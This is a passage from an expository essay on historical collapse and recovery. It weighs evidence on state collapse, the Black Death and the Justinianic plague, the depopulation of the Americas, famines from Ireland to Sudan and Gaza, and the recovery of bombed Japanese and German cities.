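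Kemp also argues that many people were better off after a state fell. *Resilience* repeats one calculation that put wealth inequality in the late western Roman Empire at three-quarters of the theoretical maximum, at which one person owns everything beyond what the rest need to live. After the empire fell, people in its former territory seem to have grown taller and healthier.

The blog essay *Rome* (2022), by a historian of Rome, accepts that people probably grew taller but argues that many other measures of well-being became much worse. City life in the west collapsed with the empire. Taller skeletons are also ambiguous evidence, because they come from people who lived through the collapse or were born after it. If the population had shrunk, the survivors would have had more land and food each, even under equally greedy rulers. This is a selection effect, since those who died in the wars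 and famines of the transition could not benefit from what came next.

Kemp does not expect a modern collapse to bring such benefits, and considers self-destruction the most likely future for today's global civilisation. In an earlier essay, which Brewminate republished, Kemp warns that failing states now have far more destructive weapons, and that tightly connected networks can spread failure between countries. Most people now also depend on distant suppliers, whereas people in most ancient states could go back to farming for themselves. These arguments seem sound, but they rest on differences between the modern world and the states in the dataset, so the dataset's statistics cannot test them.

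### Political participation and climate disasters

If narrow rule makes states fragile, societies that shared power should have coped better with shocks. The anthropologist Peter Peregrine tested this in *Social Resilience to Climate-Related Disasters in Ancient Societies* (2018), using 33 societies and 22 climate disasters. He compared it with a rival idea from psychology, that societies with strict and well-enforced norms do better, and the results favoured shared power.

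Peregrine later applied a similar test to the cold period that began in 536, when the first of three large volcanic eruptions dimmed the sun across the northern hemisphere. Temperatures fell by 1 to 2°C. He scored 20 societies on how widely their leaders shared power, and on how much six things changed after 536, including population, conflict and regional organisation. Societies whose leaders shared power less widely changed more. The correlation was 0.465, so differences in participation accounted for about 22% of the variation in change. His explanation in *Participation, inclusion, democracy, and resilience* is that wide participation makes a society more flexible, and that strong ties between people make them more likely to help one another.

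With only 20 cases, the estimate is very imprecise. A standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.03 to 0.75, so the true relationship could be strong or close to zero. When Peregrine examined the six changes separately, only the link with conflict was statistically significant. That link disappeared when he controlled for the number of levels of government, while links with population and three kinds of organisation became significant. He also treats less change as greater resilience, so a society that reorganised itself to feed its people would score badly. Teotihuacan, in central Mexico, is one prominent case that does not fit the pattern. Archaeologists often cite it as a city without glorified individual rulers, but Seshat's coders link its decline to the same volcanic winter.

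### Collapse or transformation?

The best-known popular account, Jared Diamond's *Collapse: How Societies Choose to Fail or Succeed* (2005), attributes the fall of past societies to environmental damage, climate change, hostile neighbours, the loss of trading partners and, above all, the societies' own responses to these problems. In *Questioning Collapse* (2009), the archaeologists Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee and 13 other contributors re-examined Diamond's cases and argued that most of these societies had changed form and carried on. The book includes photographs of these societies' living descendants. Tainter admired the effort, but complained in a review that some contributors had accepted Diamond's idea that societies choose to succeed or fail.

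Part of the dispute is about facts and can be settled with evidence. Diamond argued that the people of Rapa Nui felled their forests, and that hunger and war then cut the population before Europeans first arrived in 1722. In *Questioning Collapse*, Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo blamed much of the deforestation on rats that ate the palm seeds, and blamed the population loss on diseases and slave raids after European contact. In 2024 Moreno-Mayar and colleagues studied the genomes of 15 islanders who lived between about 1670 and 1950 and found no sign of a population crash in the seventeenth century, so Diamond was probably wrong about the timing of the population loss.

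Whether a case counts as a collapse depends partly on the definition. Tainter counts any rapid, large loss of political complexity, and Diamond counts a drastic fall in either population or complexity. Monte Albán qualifies under both definitions because its state broke apart. It would not qualify if collapse also required the loss of the food supply, since more people than ever were living in the valley. *Questioning Collapse* gives the most weight to whether a people and its culture continued.

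The Classic Maya are a harder case because both descriptions fit. In the Copán Valley, in present-day Honduras, the population fell from about 28,000 in the late eighth century to about 15,000 by 900, and monument building stopped across the Maya region. Yet several million people speak Mayan languages today. Both sides can accept these facts. More excavation could show how many of the missing 13,000 people died early and how many moved away, but it would not settle whether to call the change a collapse.

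## Histories of plague: Europe after 1347 and the Americas after 1492

Archaeologists cannot tell how many of Copán's missing people died and how many left. Historians of later epidemics sometimes know more, because clerks recorded deaths, wages, prices and taxes. At one extreme, the Black Death killed perhaps two-fifths of Europe's people in about five years, yet in parts of the continent ordinary workers were better paid for generations afterwards. At the other, epidemics and conquest reduced the population of the Americas by about nine-tenths in a century, and most of the survivors came under foreign rule.

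### Counting the dead in Europe

The Black Death was an epidemic of plague, a bacterial disease that spreads mainly through the fleas of rats. It reached Sicily from the Crimea in October 1347 and had crossed most of Europe by 1352. The bubonic form killed 70–80% of those who fell ill, usually within ten days.

No government counted its people before and after the Black Death. In their survey *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020) describe how historians estimate the toll in individual places from tax lists, wills, parish registers, chronicles and tombstones. These sources give death rates for 274 localities. The average, weighted by population, is about 40%, within the usual estimate of 30–60% for Europe as a whole.

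Death rates varied widely between cities. The plague killed about 60% of people in Venice and Florence, but a much smaller share in Milan. Trento lost 80% of its population and nearby Verona 45%. Large, crowded or well-connected cities did no worse on average than others, so much of the variation seems to have been due to chance. Researchers can therefore compare hard-hit cities with luckier ones and attribute later differences to the plague.

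Estimates of the plague's death toll across Europe are weakest where they generalize from single places to the whole continent. The best records come from a few regions of western Europe, and many concern towns, although at least three-quarters of the people in every region lived in the countryside. Historians then applied the results to places such as Bohemia and Finland, for which they had no direct evidence. *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity* (Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues, 2022) uses pollen instead. Growing grain took a lot of labour, so a region that lost half its workers should have sown less, and shrubs and then trees should have taken over the empty fields. The team gathered 1,634 samples from 261 lakes and wetlands in 21 regions, and compared the century before 1350 with the century after. They checked the pollen from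 Sweden and Poland against the two countries' payments of a papal tax, and both sources pointed to decline in Sweden and growth in Poland.

Grain pollen fell sharply in parts of Scandinavia, France, western Germany, Greece and central Italy. It held steady or rose in much of central and eastern Europe, and in Ireland and Iberia. Izdebski and his co-authors conclude that the plague cannot have killed half the population everywhere.

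The team is probably right about the regions where farming expanded. The case is less clear where the pollen barely changed, because samples were on average 58 years apart and newcomers could have taken over dead farmers' fields, as at Slieveanorra. The team replies that a population could not recover from such a loss within a century, and that comparisons over 25 and 50 years gave mostly the same results. Spain remains a puzzle because economists who have reconstructed its output think the plague badly disrupted farming there. The team also had too little pollen to assess central and northern England or the Low Countries.

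If the plague did miss large areas, emptied regions could draw on unharmed neighbours, which makes Europe's recovery a weaker precedent for a disaster that strikes everywhere.

### From labour shortage to higher wages

Jedwab and colleagues call the Black Death a comparatively "pure" shock, because it killed people but left land, animals and buildings untouched. Each survivor therefore had more to work with, but at first most of them benefited little. Crops stood unharvested and builders stopped work. In England, prices rose by 27% between 1348 and 1350, and the purchasing power of wages fell by about 20%. In Florence, however, unskilled workers could buy 87% more with their wages by 1350.

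Employers and rulers tried to stop pay from rising. England's Ordinance of Labourers (1349) and Statute of Labourers (1351) capped wages, and France passed a similar law in 1351. The English caps worked for most of the 1350s and then gradually failed, because workers were willing to pay a small fine to take a much better job. Some towns competed openly for workers. Orvieto, in Italy, offered immigrants citizenship and ten years free of taxes and military service. English real wages kept rising until the mid-fifteenth century.

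A simple model shows why land mattered so much. If a population falls from *L*₀ to *L*₁ while the land stays the same, income per person is multiplied by

[(1 − *φ*) + *φ*√(*L*₀ / *L*₁)]²

where *φ* is the share of income that comes from land and other natural resources. (This version assumes that people can substitute labour for land fairly easily.) With *φ* at 0.75, a loss of 40% raises the survivors' income by about half. At 0.3, roughly the figure for poor countries today, they gain 18%, and at 0.05 only 3%. People in an industrial economy could therefore expect little of the medieval bonus, even if they kept every factory running.

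The model also leaves out the harm done by losing customers, traders and specialists. In England output per person grew more slowly than wages, and in Spain it fell. People may also have worked less, since the number of weekday holidays in England rose from 20–27 to about 40. The historian John Hatcher doubts that this was a golden age of leisure, and argues that farm labourers could not find work all year at the high daily rates recorded. Still, the evidence that inequality fell somewhat is fairly good. The richest tenth owned 65–70% of wealth in the early fourteenth century and about 50% by 1450, although these figures come mainly from Italy.

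After the plague, many English landowners switched from grain to sheep, which needed fewer workers, and woodland spread over poor soils. More than 1,300 English villages disappeared between 1350 and 1500, though the plague itself emptied few of them. Counties where fewer people had died lost more villages, because survivors left for higher wages elsewhere.

### How long recovery took

City populations recovered slowly. The same three economists reported on VoxEU, a website for economic research, that for every ten percentage points of extra mortality, a city's population was still 8.7 points lower by 1400. The difference had disappeared by about 1500, and *Pandemics and Cities* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) reports that the average city regained its earlier size within two centuries. Ports, river towns and places where Roman roads crossed did best. Winchester, which had between 5,000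 and 8,000 people before the plague, had 3,000 in 1377 and never recovered. Estimates for single cities can be unreliable. The three economists' survey gives Florence's recovery time as 30 years in one passage and 30 centuries in another.

Cities refilled mainly through migration, since deaths usually outnumbered births in medieval towns. York admitted several times its usual number of new freemen, or full citizens, in the year of the plague. Migration reduced the population of the places people left, so the growth of cities overstates Europe's recovery. In many regions the population kept falling until about 1450, partly because plague kept returning. England had about five million people in 1300 and three million in 1500.

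### The same disease in England and Egypt

Plague also devastated Egypt, but wages there fell instead of rising as they did in England. Jedwab and colleagues summarise an explanation by the historian Stuart Borsch. English farming relied on rain, so survivors could abandon the worst fields and concentrate on the best. Egypt's farms depended on canals and dykes along the Nile, which needed the same upkeep no matter how many people survived.

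If a district's canals need 10,000 days of digging a year, a thousand workers owe ten days each. If plague kills 400 of them, the rest owe almost 17. In Egypt, the irrigation system fell into disrepair after the plague, floods damaged fields, and harvests shrank. Some farmers turned to banditry, which made repairs harder. Real wages in Cairo fell for about a century.

Borsch's argument fits the facts, though Egypt and England differ in many ways besides irrigation. Egypt's experience is also closer to the modern case than England's, because power grids and water systems have high fixed costs too. Survivors gain from having more land and equipment per person only if they can run them with fewer people.

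Political power also mattered, because scarce workers could bargain only where nobody could force them to stay. Serfdom, which tied peasants to a lord's land, declined in western Europe after the plague, but lords in eastern Europe imposed or tightened it after 1500.

### The massacres of Jews

Many Christians blamed Jews for the plague. At least 363 European cities had a Jewish community just before the epidemic, and neighbours and rulers killed or expelled about half of these communities.

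In a sample of 124 cities, Jedwab and colleagues found that the onset of plague set off persecutions of Jews, but that higher mortality made them less likely. They argue that a city that had lost much of its population had more need of its Jewish lenders, merchants and doctors. Jews were safer where they lent money, unless other lenders were close by. They were in more danger where the plague arrived around Christmas or Easter, when Christians traditionally blamed Jews for the death of Jesus. Because the date of arrival was largely a matter of chance, this is good evidence that prejudice had an effect of its own.

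A study of 340 Jewish communities in the Holy Roman Empire found the worst violence in self-governing cities and lands under bishops. Jews were safer under the emperor or a major secular prince, perhaps because a strong ruler had more to lose from their destruction. Peregrine's finding that societies with shared power changed less after 536 does not cover this kind of failure, since a city could keep its council, walls and trade and still murder a minority. The violence seems to have harmed the attackers' cities, which grew about 30% more slowly per century than cities that protected their Jews, although other differences between them may account for part of the gap.

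### The dispute over the Justinianic plague

An earlier pandemic of the same disease began in 541, in the reign of the emperor Justinian, and returned in waves until about 750. Scholars disagree about whether it was a catastrophe. According to *Modeling the Justinianic Plague* (2020), the highest estimates are that it killed between a quarter and half of the Eastern Roman Empire's people within a few years. In *The Justinianic Plague* (2019), Mordechai, Eisenberg and colleagues compared laws, coins, papyri, inscriptions, pollen and burials, and found continuity and no sign of deaths on that scale.

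In a 2021 reply, the historian Peter Sarris pointed to a burst of emergency laws between 542 and 545, the University of Cambridge reported. They included wage and price controls in 544 much like those England adopted eight centuries later. The government also issued lighter gold coins. Sarris adds that a state's survival doesn't mean the disaster was small.

New evidence comes from a mass grave of about 230 people in a disused racetrack in Jerash, Jordan. *Genetic Evidence of Yersinia pestis from the First Pandemic* (Adapa, Hendrix and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly identical plague DNA from five of them, the first such DNA from the eastern Mediterranean. A follow-up study suggests that the grave filled within days and that many of the dead had grown up elsewhere, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Dead Bodies Filled a Mass Grave When the First Plague Pandemic Struck* (2026). These findings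 make it hard to call the plague trivial in Jerash. But 230 people were only about 1% of a city of 20,000, and one grave is not enough to establish the death rate across the empire.

### Counting the dead in the Americas

The starting population is also the main uncertainty for the Americas. Spaniards reached Mexico in 1519 but took no full census until 1568. Researchers estimate the earlier population from tribute records, reported army sizes, the remains of houses and how much food the land could produce. Each method requires bold assumptions. Scholars have used a single friar's report about the island of Hispaniola to derive populations ranging from 60,000 to 8 million.

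Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, combined 119 published estimates for seven regions in every possible way. The median total for 1492 was 60.5 million, and the middle half of the results lay between 44.8 and 78.2 million. For 1600 they used six million, the median of five published totals. The choice of starting figure changes the number of deaths far more than it changes the rate:

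| Estimate for 1492 | Population | Decline if six million remained in 1600 |
|---|---|---|
| Kroeber (1939) | 8.4 million | 29% |
| Figure common in later reviews | 40 million | 85% |
| Denevan (1992) | 54 million | 89% |
| Koch and colleagues (2019) | 60.5 million | 90% |
| Dobyns (1966) | 112 million | 95% |

The lowest figures come from scholars who used early colonial counts to estimate the population before contact, but those counts omit everyone who died before counting began. Koch's team combined estimates without judging their quality, so their range shows how far scholars disagree, and the true figure could lie outside it.

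Other evidence supports a very large loss of population in many places. In the Jemez province of the southwestern United States, archaeologists found that the population fell by 87% between 1541 and 1640. The pollen evidence is more mixed. At 14 sites in Central and South America with signs of human activity, researchers link vegetation changes to depopulation at seven. Land use increased at four, and people had abandoned the other three before Columbus sailed.

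### Why recovery failed

The people of the Americas had no immunity to smallpox, measles, influenza and several other diseases that Europeans and enslaved Africans brought with them. A single epidemic often killed 30% of a population, which is no worse than the Black Death, but another soon followed. A population that grows by 0.5% a year needs about 70 years to make up a loss of 30%. If eight such epidemics strike it 15 years apart, only a tenth of the people are left after 120 years. Some outbreaks were far worse than this example assumes. The one that struck Mexico in 1545 may have killed 80% of the population.

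Disease was only part of the cause of the population collapse in the Americas. Europe suffered repeated plagues too, and its population stagnated for a century, but Europeans kept their land and governments. The smallpox of 1520 killed perhaps 30–50% of Mexico's people while Hernán Cortés and his Indigenous allies were at war with the Aztecs, and the Aztec capital fell the next year. Colonists then enslaved people or moved them by force. With so many sick, dead or taken away, fields went unplanted and patients had no one to nurse them, so hunger killed more people and fewer children were born. Koch and colleagues think disease caused most of the deaths, though nobody can neatly separate its toll from that of war and forced labour, because each made the others worse. They report no evidence for some scientists' suggestion that low genetic diversity made the epidemics deadlier.

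Indigenous people in the Americas took active steps to survive epidemics. In *You Won't Survive the Apocalypse Alone* (2021), the archaeologist Chris Begley describes research by the historian Paul Kelton on the Cherokee, in what is now the southeastern United States, who avoided outsiders, secluded the sick and held cleansing rituals. Kelton credits such measures with "retarding mortality rates and curtailing the spread of contagions". Elsewhere in the Americas, survivors of different peoples joined together in new villages. Europeans had also had to learn how to limit contagion, and their first known quarantine, at Ragusa on the Adriatic, dates from 1377, three decades after the Black Death arrived.

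Begley gives no death rates for communities that did and did not isolate the sick, so the number of lives saved is unknown. The Cherokee survived as a people and are today one of the largest Indigenous nations in the United States. But they lost their land in 1838 and 1839, when the United States Army drove most of them west to what is now Oklahoma, and thousands died.

The scarcity of workers had opposite effects in Europe and the Americas. In England, labourers could bargain because they were able to move and no outside power had taken control of the land. In Spanish America, colonists had reason to use more force on the people who remained. Keeping a government was not enough to restore prosperity, as happened in Egypt. But Europeans who adapted could usually keep what they gained, while in the Americas a stronger adversary could take it from them.

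## Histories of famine: when food shortage becomes mass death

A famine is an episode of extreme hunger that causes excess deaths, either from starvation or from diseases that kill malnourished people. In the Americas, hunger added to the death toll of epidemics. Most recorded famines followed a bad harvest, but many bad harvests killed few people, and much of the research on famine is about why.

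### Losing the means to obtain food

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Starvation and Exchange Entitlements* (1977) that people starve when they lose the means to obtain food, challenging the common belief that famine simply means too little food. He used *entitlement* to mean the food a person can lawfully get by growing it, buying it or receiving it from others.

Suppose a family needs 10 kilograms of rice a week. A farm labourer earns 20 rupees a week, and rice costs 1 rupee a kilogram. If the price rises to 4 rupees and the wage doesn't change, the labourer can buy only 5 kilograms. *Poverty and Famines*, a London Review of Books review of Sen's 1981 book of the same name, contrasts such a labourer with a sharecropper, who is paid with part of the crop. If the sharecropper normally takes home 12 kilograms a week and the harvest falls by 10%, the family still has 10.8. A village barber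 might do worst, because customers put off haircuts just as rice becomes more expensive.

Even a small shortage can be deadly if a few people bear all of it. If everyone normally eats the same amount, supply drops by 5%, and the richest four-fifths go on eating as before, the poorest fifth lose a quarter of their food.

### The dispute over Bengal

Sen's best-known case is the Bengal famine of 1943, in British India. Osmani puts the death toll at two to three million in *The Entitlement Approach to Famine*. Sen claimed that Bengal had at least 11% more food in 1943 than in 1941, when there was no famine, according to *Professor Sen's version*, a critic's summary. He blamed wartime inflation. Military spending raised incomes in and around Calcutta, so people there could pay more for rice, while rural labourers' wages fell far behind its price.

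Sen's critics think the Bengal food shortage of 1943 was real. Bowbrick (2020), in *Toxic famine research and how it suppresses its critics*, accuses Sen of misrepresenting the evidence and warns that bad theories of famine can stop governments from taking the right action. The paper is polemical, but its concern is reasonable, because officials who believe there is enough food may hunt for hoarders when they should be importing grain. Bengal's crop statistics were unreliable. A cyclone and a fungal disease had damaged the rice harvest of late 1942, and Japan's conquest of Burma had cut off imports. When the provincial government searched for hidden stocks in mid-1943, it found little.

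That search is hard to reconcile with Sen's account, and the shortage was probably larger than he believed. His general theory can still hold, since a shortage also kills through its effect on prices and wages, and in Bengal it killed mainly the rural poor. Imports could have relieved the shortage, but the British government refused or cut back repeated requests for ships to bring in grain.

Bangladesh in 1974 fits Sen's theory better. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) describes how food prices soared although neither food production nor food per person had fallen significantly. Severe floods led people to expect a shortage, and panic buying and speculation then created one. Price differences between districts also widened, a sign that traders were not moving food to where it was most needed.

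### Ireland, 1845–1852

By the 1840s about three million of Ireland's 8.5 million people ate little except potatoes. Many labourers received a plot of potato ground instead of cash wages, so they had no money to buy other food if the crop failed. Most of them grew the Lumper, a variety with little resistance to potato blight. The blight arrived in 1845 and destroyed about a third of that year's crop and most of the next.

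The government in London changed its relief policy several times:

1. In 1845 Sir Robert Peel's government bought American maize, sold it cheaply and started public works. Few people starved that winter.
2. From the summer of 1846 Lord John Russell's government left the food supply mostly to private traders and relied on public works, which employed about 700,000 people by March 1847. Wages fell behind food prices, and hungry people broke stones outdoors through a hard winter.
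3. In the spring of 1847 it replaced the works with soup kitchens, which fed about three million people a day by July. Deaths fell.
4. That autumn it closed the kitchens and left relief to workhouses and local taxes, which were lowest where need was greatest. Families who held more than a quarter of an acre had to give up their land to qualify. The blight returned in 1848, and people continued to die in large numbers for several years.

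The soup kitchens are the strongest evidence that the later deaths were avoidable, because they showed that the state could feed the hungry at a modest cost. It is less clear whether the deaths in the winter of 1846–47 were avoidable. Merchants kept exporting grain, and a ban might have helped for a few months, but the exports contained far less food than the lost potatoes. Large maize imports did not arrive until the spring. England had the same government, but its last population crisis that may have involved famine was in 1741–42.

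The Irish famine killed about a million people, mostly through infectious diseases, and more than a million had left by 1851. The census counted 8.2 million people in 1841, 6.6 million in 1851 and only 4.4 million in 1911. Even today the island has about seven million. Winchester also failed to recover from the Black Death, but in Ireland this happened to a whole country. Emigrants sent money home for their relatives' fares, landlords turned small farms into pasture, and those who stayed married later or not at all.

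Wages in Ireland rose in the decades after the famine, and many survivors and their children did better, at home or abroad. Leaving was the most effective adaptation available to them, and it worked because Britain and North America had food and jobs.

### China, 1959–1961

China's famine of 1959-1961 was the deadliest on record. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates of 16.5 million, 30 million and 45 million deaths. The estimates vary widely because demographers have to judge how many deaths went unregistered and how many would have happened without the famine.

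By 1959 the Chinese state controlled almost every way of obtaining food. It had merged farms into collectives, banned private grain storage and markets, and stopped villagers from moving away. Around November each year, officials took grain from the collectives for cities, exports and reserves, and communal kitchens served what was left. The harvest fell in 1959, partly because the government had diverted labour and other resources to industry. The kitchens ran out of food in early 1960, and deaths peaked that spring.

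Meng and colleagues calculated that, even after officials had taken their share, the countryside as a whole had almost three times the food needed to prevent mass death. Some places must therefore have had far less than others. The researchers found that provinces producing more food per person had higher mortality, but only in the famine years. Officials had exaggerated harvests, so the team estimated production from weather, soils, land area and rural population. Counties had no usable death records, so the team counted the people born around the famine who were still alive in 1990 and found fewer of them in counties better suited to growing grain.

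Their explanation is that the state fixed each region's quota in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from more productive regions. An invented example with two regions of equal population shows how this could reverse their fortunes:

| Grain per person | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 kg | 250 kg |
| Quota, fixed in advance | 200 kg | 50 kg |
| Actual harvest, 20% lower | 320 kg | 200 kg |
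| Left to eat | 120 kg | 150 kg |

If each person needs 130 kg of grain to survive, the two regions together have enough, but people in the more productive one starve. If the state had instead taken the same percentages of the actual harvest, 50% and 20%, both regions would have kept 160 kg per person, and the state would have collected a fifth less grain.

Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32–43% of the deaths. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it is less certain than the geographical pattern, which they found in several independent kinds of data. Their estimate leaves more than half the deaths to other causes. An earlier study by Kung and Chen attributed about 16% to the radicalism of provincial leaders, who took more grain. The state did not adjust quotas, partly because it had little capacity to gather accurate news and political tensions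 discouraged officials from reporting bad harvests.

From 1961 the government imported grain, lowered quotas and let families farm small private plots again. According to official figures, China's population was back above its 1959 level by the end of 1962. Births rebounded and almost nobody could emigrate, so the population recovered far faster than Ireland's, although China's famine had killed many times more people.

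### Food shocks that governments contained

While Bengal starved, the same government in London kept Britain fed. Britain had imported about two-thirds of its food before the Second World War, and submarine attacks and a shortage of ships roughly halved the tonnage of food imports. The government began rationing in January 1940, controlled prices, subsidised basic foods, and paid farmers to plough up grassland for grain and potatoes. It never rationed bread or potatoes during the war, so people who were still hungry could fill up on them. Infant mortality rose at first but had fallen below its pre-war level by the end of the war.

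In Sen's terms, ration books and controlled prices gave nearly everyone an entitlement to food that richer neighbours could not bid away. Equal sharing can also keep a population fed through a large shortage. If people normally eat 3,000 calories a day each and need 2,100, they can lose 30% of their food before an equal ration becomes too small. But Britain also had outside help, because Canada and the United States had food to spare and ships still got through.

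Maharashtra, a state in western India with about 50 million people, is a better test of what a poor country can do than Britain, which was rich. After three years of drought, its grain harvest in 1972–73 was less than half what it had been in the late 1960s. The state government hired almost five million people at the peak to build roads and dig reservoirs, and paid them in cash. Because these workers could buy food, grain came in from other parts of India, and subsidised shops also sold more grain. Demographers think there were still excess deaths, perhaps on the order of 100,000, but that is about 0.2% of the population. Ireland had also hired a similar share of its people for public works, but Maharashtra did so before most of the workers were starving, and it could bring in food by rail and road.

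### The long fall in famine deaths

Far fewer people die in famines today than a century ago. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* counts about 130 million deaths between 1870 and 1970, and fewer than nine million between 1970 and 2022. Average annual deaths fell from about 1.3 million to less than 0.2 million, even though the world's population was much larger in the later period. New famines became only slightly less frequent, from about five a decade before 1950 to about four afterwards, so deaths fell mainly because famines killed fewer people.

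Our World in Data attributes the decline in famine deaths to higher crop yields, better transport and health care, less poverty, fewer large wars, the spread of democracy, and emergency aid. These causes are hard to separate because many of them improved together. The figures for individual famines are often rough, but the decline is large enough to show up with either high or low estimates.

However, the catalogue includes only famines that killed at least 100,000 people, whatever the size of the population (Our World in Data, *Famines and the deaths in them*, 2025). It leaves out food shocks that governments contained, and would also leave out a famine that killed 50,000 people in a small country. Researchers therefore cannot use it to calculate how often food shocks turn into famines.

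The decline has also stalled. The World Peace Foundation estimates that about as many people died in the most recent five years as in the whole period from 1990 to 2000.

### Declared famines, 2024–2026

Aid agencies and governments now rely on the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a UN-backed system with five phases of hunger. For an area to be in famine, the worst phase, at least 20% of households must face an extreme lack of food, about 30% of children must be acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 must be dying each day from hunger or the diseases it brings. If deaths continued at that rate, the area would lose about 7% of its people in a year.

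According to FEWS NET (2026), an American early-warning service, analysts identified famine in July 2024 in a camp for displaced people near El Fasher, in Sudan's Darfur region. In August 2025 the IPC reported that 514,000 people in Gaza, almost a quarter of the population, were in famine. Al-Monitor's *Gaza no longer has famine says global hunger monitor* (2025) notes that the Israeli military agency that coordinates aid disputed this. That November the IPC confirmed famine in El Fasher itself and in Kadugli, another Sudanese city, according to the Food Security Portal. UN News (2026) reported that 2025 was the first year with two separate famines since the UN and its partners began their annual report on food crises.

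Gaza and Sudan are no longer classified as having areas in famine, for different reasons. On 19 December 2025 the UN (2025) announced that no part of Gaza was in famine, after a ceasefire in October had let in more aid and commercial food. In May 2026 the IPC's *SUDAN* (2026) reported no area of Sudan in famine, but conditions in El Fasher and Kadugli had improved largely because the starving people had moved elsewhere. About 19.5 million Sudanese, 41% of the population, were still severely short of food.

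The classification also depends on evidence that war makes hard to collect. In Um Baru, in North Darfur, surveyors found 52.9% of young children acutely malnourished, far above the famine threshold, but the IPC classified the area only as at risk of famine and warned that its data there were limited.

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Food Programme issued the latest assessment, *El Niño adds new hunger hotspots as conflict continues to drive risk* (2026), on 27 November. The agencies named no area as currently in famine, but they found a risk of famine through January 2027 in 13 areas of Sudan and malnutrition already above famine thresholds in two camps in South Darfur. allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) gives malnutrition rates of 38% and 30.8% for two such camps. The most recent analysis for South Sudan had found a risk of famine in four counties up to July.

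### Are modern famines mainly political?

Gaza provides strong evidence that war and blocked access to food can cause famine. The famine there ended within about two months of a ceasefire, too soon for a new harvest, because more food could reach people. The current El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that disrupts rainfall, offers a comparison. In the dry corridor of Central America, the first growing season of 2026 was the driest in four decades, and many areas lost more than 75% of their crops. FAO and its partner expect severe hunger there, but they report a risk of famine only in Sudan and South Sudan, which are at war. This comparison is provisional because the Central American lean season is still to come.

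Relief is also a political choice. Funding for food and nutrition aid in the five worst hotspots, all affected by conflict, fell from $5.1 billion in 2022 to $2.0 billion in 2025.

Sen made a stronger claim, that "there has never been a famine in a functioning multiparty democracy", because voters and a free press punish governments that let people starve. Our World in Data finds that its list of famines broadly supports this, with exceptions that depend on the definitions used. Democracies also tend to be richer, which itself helps protect them from famine. India after independence is the best evidence for Sen's claim, since it was both poor and democratic.

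Political explanations can leave out material causes, though. Northern China had similar droughts in the 1870s and the 1920s, but the earlier one led to 9–13 million deaths and the later one to about half a million. Better government probably doesn't explain the difference, since rival warlords were fighting over China in the 1920s. The country had built railways in the meantime, and relief workers could use them to move grain. If the earlier lack of railways also counted as political, every famine would, and the claim would explain nothing.

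Since about 1950, the world has usually had enough food and transport to feed any hungry region that relief could reach. Whether people died in a famine seems to have depended mainly on whether governments and armed groups let food through, and whether anyone paid for it. If a nuclear war or a huge eruption cut harvests on every continent, well-run governments could still share out the remaining food and reduce waste, but there might be no surplus elsewhere to send.

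## Economic natural experiments: how places recover from destruction

Food from elsewhere can end a famine within months, but a burnt-out city takes years to rebuild. Economists can't choose at random which cities to damage, so they study how fully places recover by using *natural experiments*, events in which chance, or some reason unrelated to a place's prospects, determined which places a shock hit. The places it spared show roughly how the others would have fared without it. Jedwab and colleagues used the Black Death in this way.

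The reason a place was damaged affects what its recovery can show. If bombers had targeted the fastest-growing cities, for example, rapid growth after the war might only be a continuation of growth that began before it.

### Bombed cities in Japan

American aircraft attacked 66 Japanese cities in the Second World War, most heavily in the last five months of the war. The raids destroyed almost half of the buildings in those cities and killed about 300,000 people. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) compared the growth of 303 Japanese cities, about four-fifths of which had escaped almost unharmed. Whether a city was bombed often had little to do with its economy. Sapporo was too far north for most bombers to reach, and the second atomic bomb fell on Nagasaki because cloud hid the first-choice target, Kokura.

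In simplified form, their equation is

growth from 1947 to 1960 = *β* × (growth from 1940 to 1947) + other factors

where growth is the change in the logarithm of a city's share of the population. If *β* is 0, bombed cities never make up their losses. If it is −1, they return fully to where they would have been. A city's population could also change during the war for reasons other than bombing, so Davis and Weinstein used only the part of the change that they could predict from deaths and destroyed buildings per resident.

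Suppose bombing cuts a city's share by 20%, from an index of 100 to 80, so that the logarithm of the share falls by 0.223. Davis and Weinstein estimated *β* at −1.048, so the logarithm should then rise by 0.234, which multiplies the share by 1.26 and brings it to 101. If *β* were 0, the share would stay at 80.

When they also allowed for each city's growth before the war, the estimate for 1960 was −0.759, which would bring the same city back to only 95. By 1965 the estimate was −1.027, or full recovery, but its margin of error is wide, so the typical bombed city could still have been missing more than a quarter of its lost growth.

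Many of the people who left may have returned. Among the cities with casualties, deaths averaged only about 1% of the population, and most of the temporary population loss came from people leaving after their houses burned down. Returning residents explain less of the recovery in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where the atomic bombs immediately killed about 21% and 8.5% of residents. Both cities returned to their pre-war growth paths, Hiroshima a little more slowly than most, so newcomers or later births must have replaced the dead.

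Davis and Weinstein think that lasting advantages of location, such as a harbour or a plain, drew people back. *The economic dynamics of city structure* (Takeda and Yamagishi, 2024) offers a different explanation for why Hiroshima's layout recovered within five years. In Takeda and Yamagishi's model, people and businesses want to be near one another, so each returns to the centre if the others do. The model also has a stable outcome in which the centre never recovers. If they are right, the recovery depended partly on people expecting it, and geography alone did not guarantee it.

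The Japanese result concerns only the relative size of cities. If every city in Japan had lost half its people, each would have kept the same share of the total, and the regression would have shown no loss. The result also cannot show whether the residents of a rebuilt city were as well off as they would have been without the war.

### Germany, Vietnam and Laos

Germany offers a comparison between two political systems. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, a blog post about such research, reports that West German cities regained their populations much as Japan's did, but East German cities did not. The same air forces had bombed both halves of the country, so the difference probably arose after the war. East Germany had a planned economy, and millions of its people left for the West.

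Vietnam was far poorer than Germany or Japan and was bombed much more heavily. Some economists would expect such a country to fall into a *poverty trap*, in which people who have lost their assets are too poor to save and invest, and so stay poor. *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam* (Miguel and Roland, 2011) looked for such traps in 584 districts. About 70% of the bombs and other munitions had fallen on a tenth of these districts. In Quang Tri province, only 11 of 3,500 villages escaped bombing.

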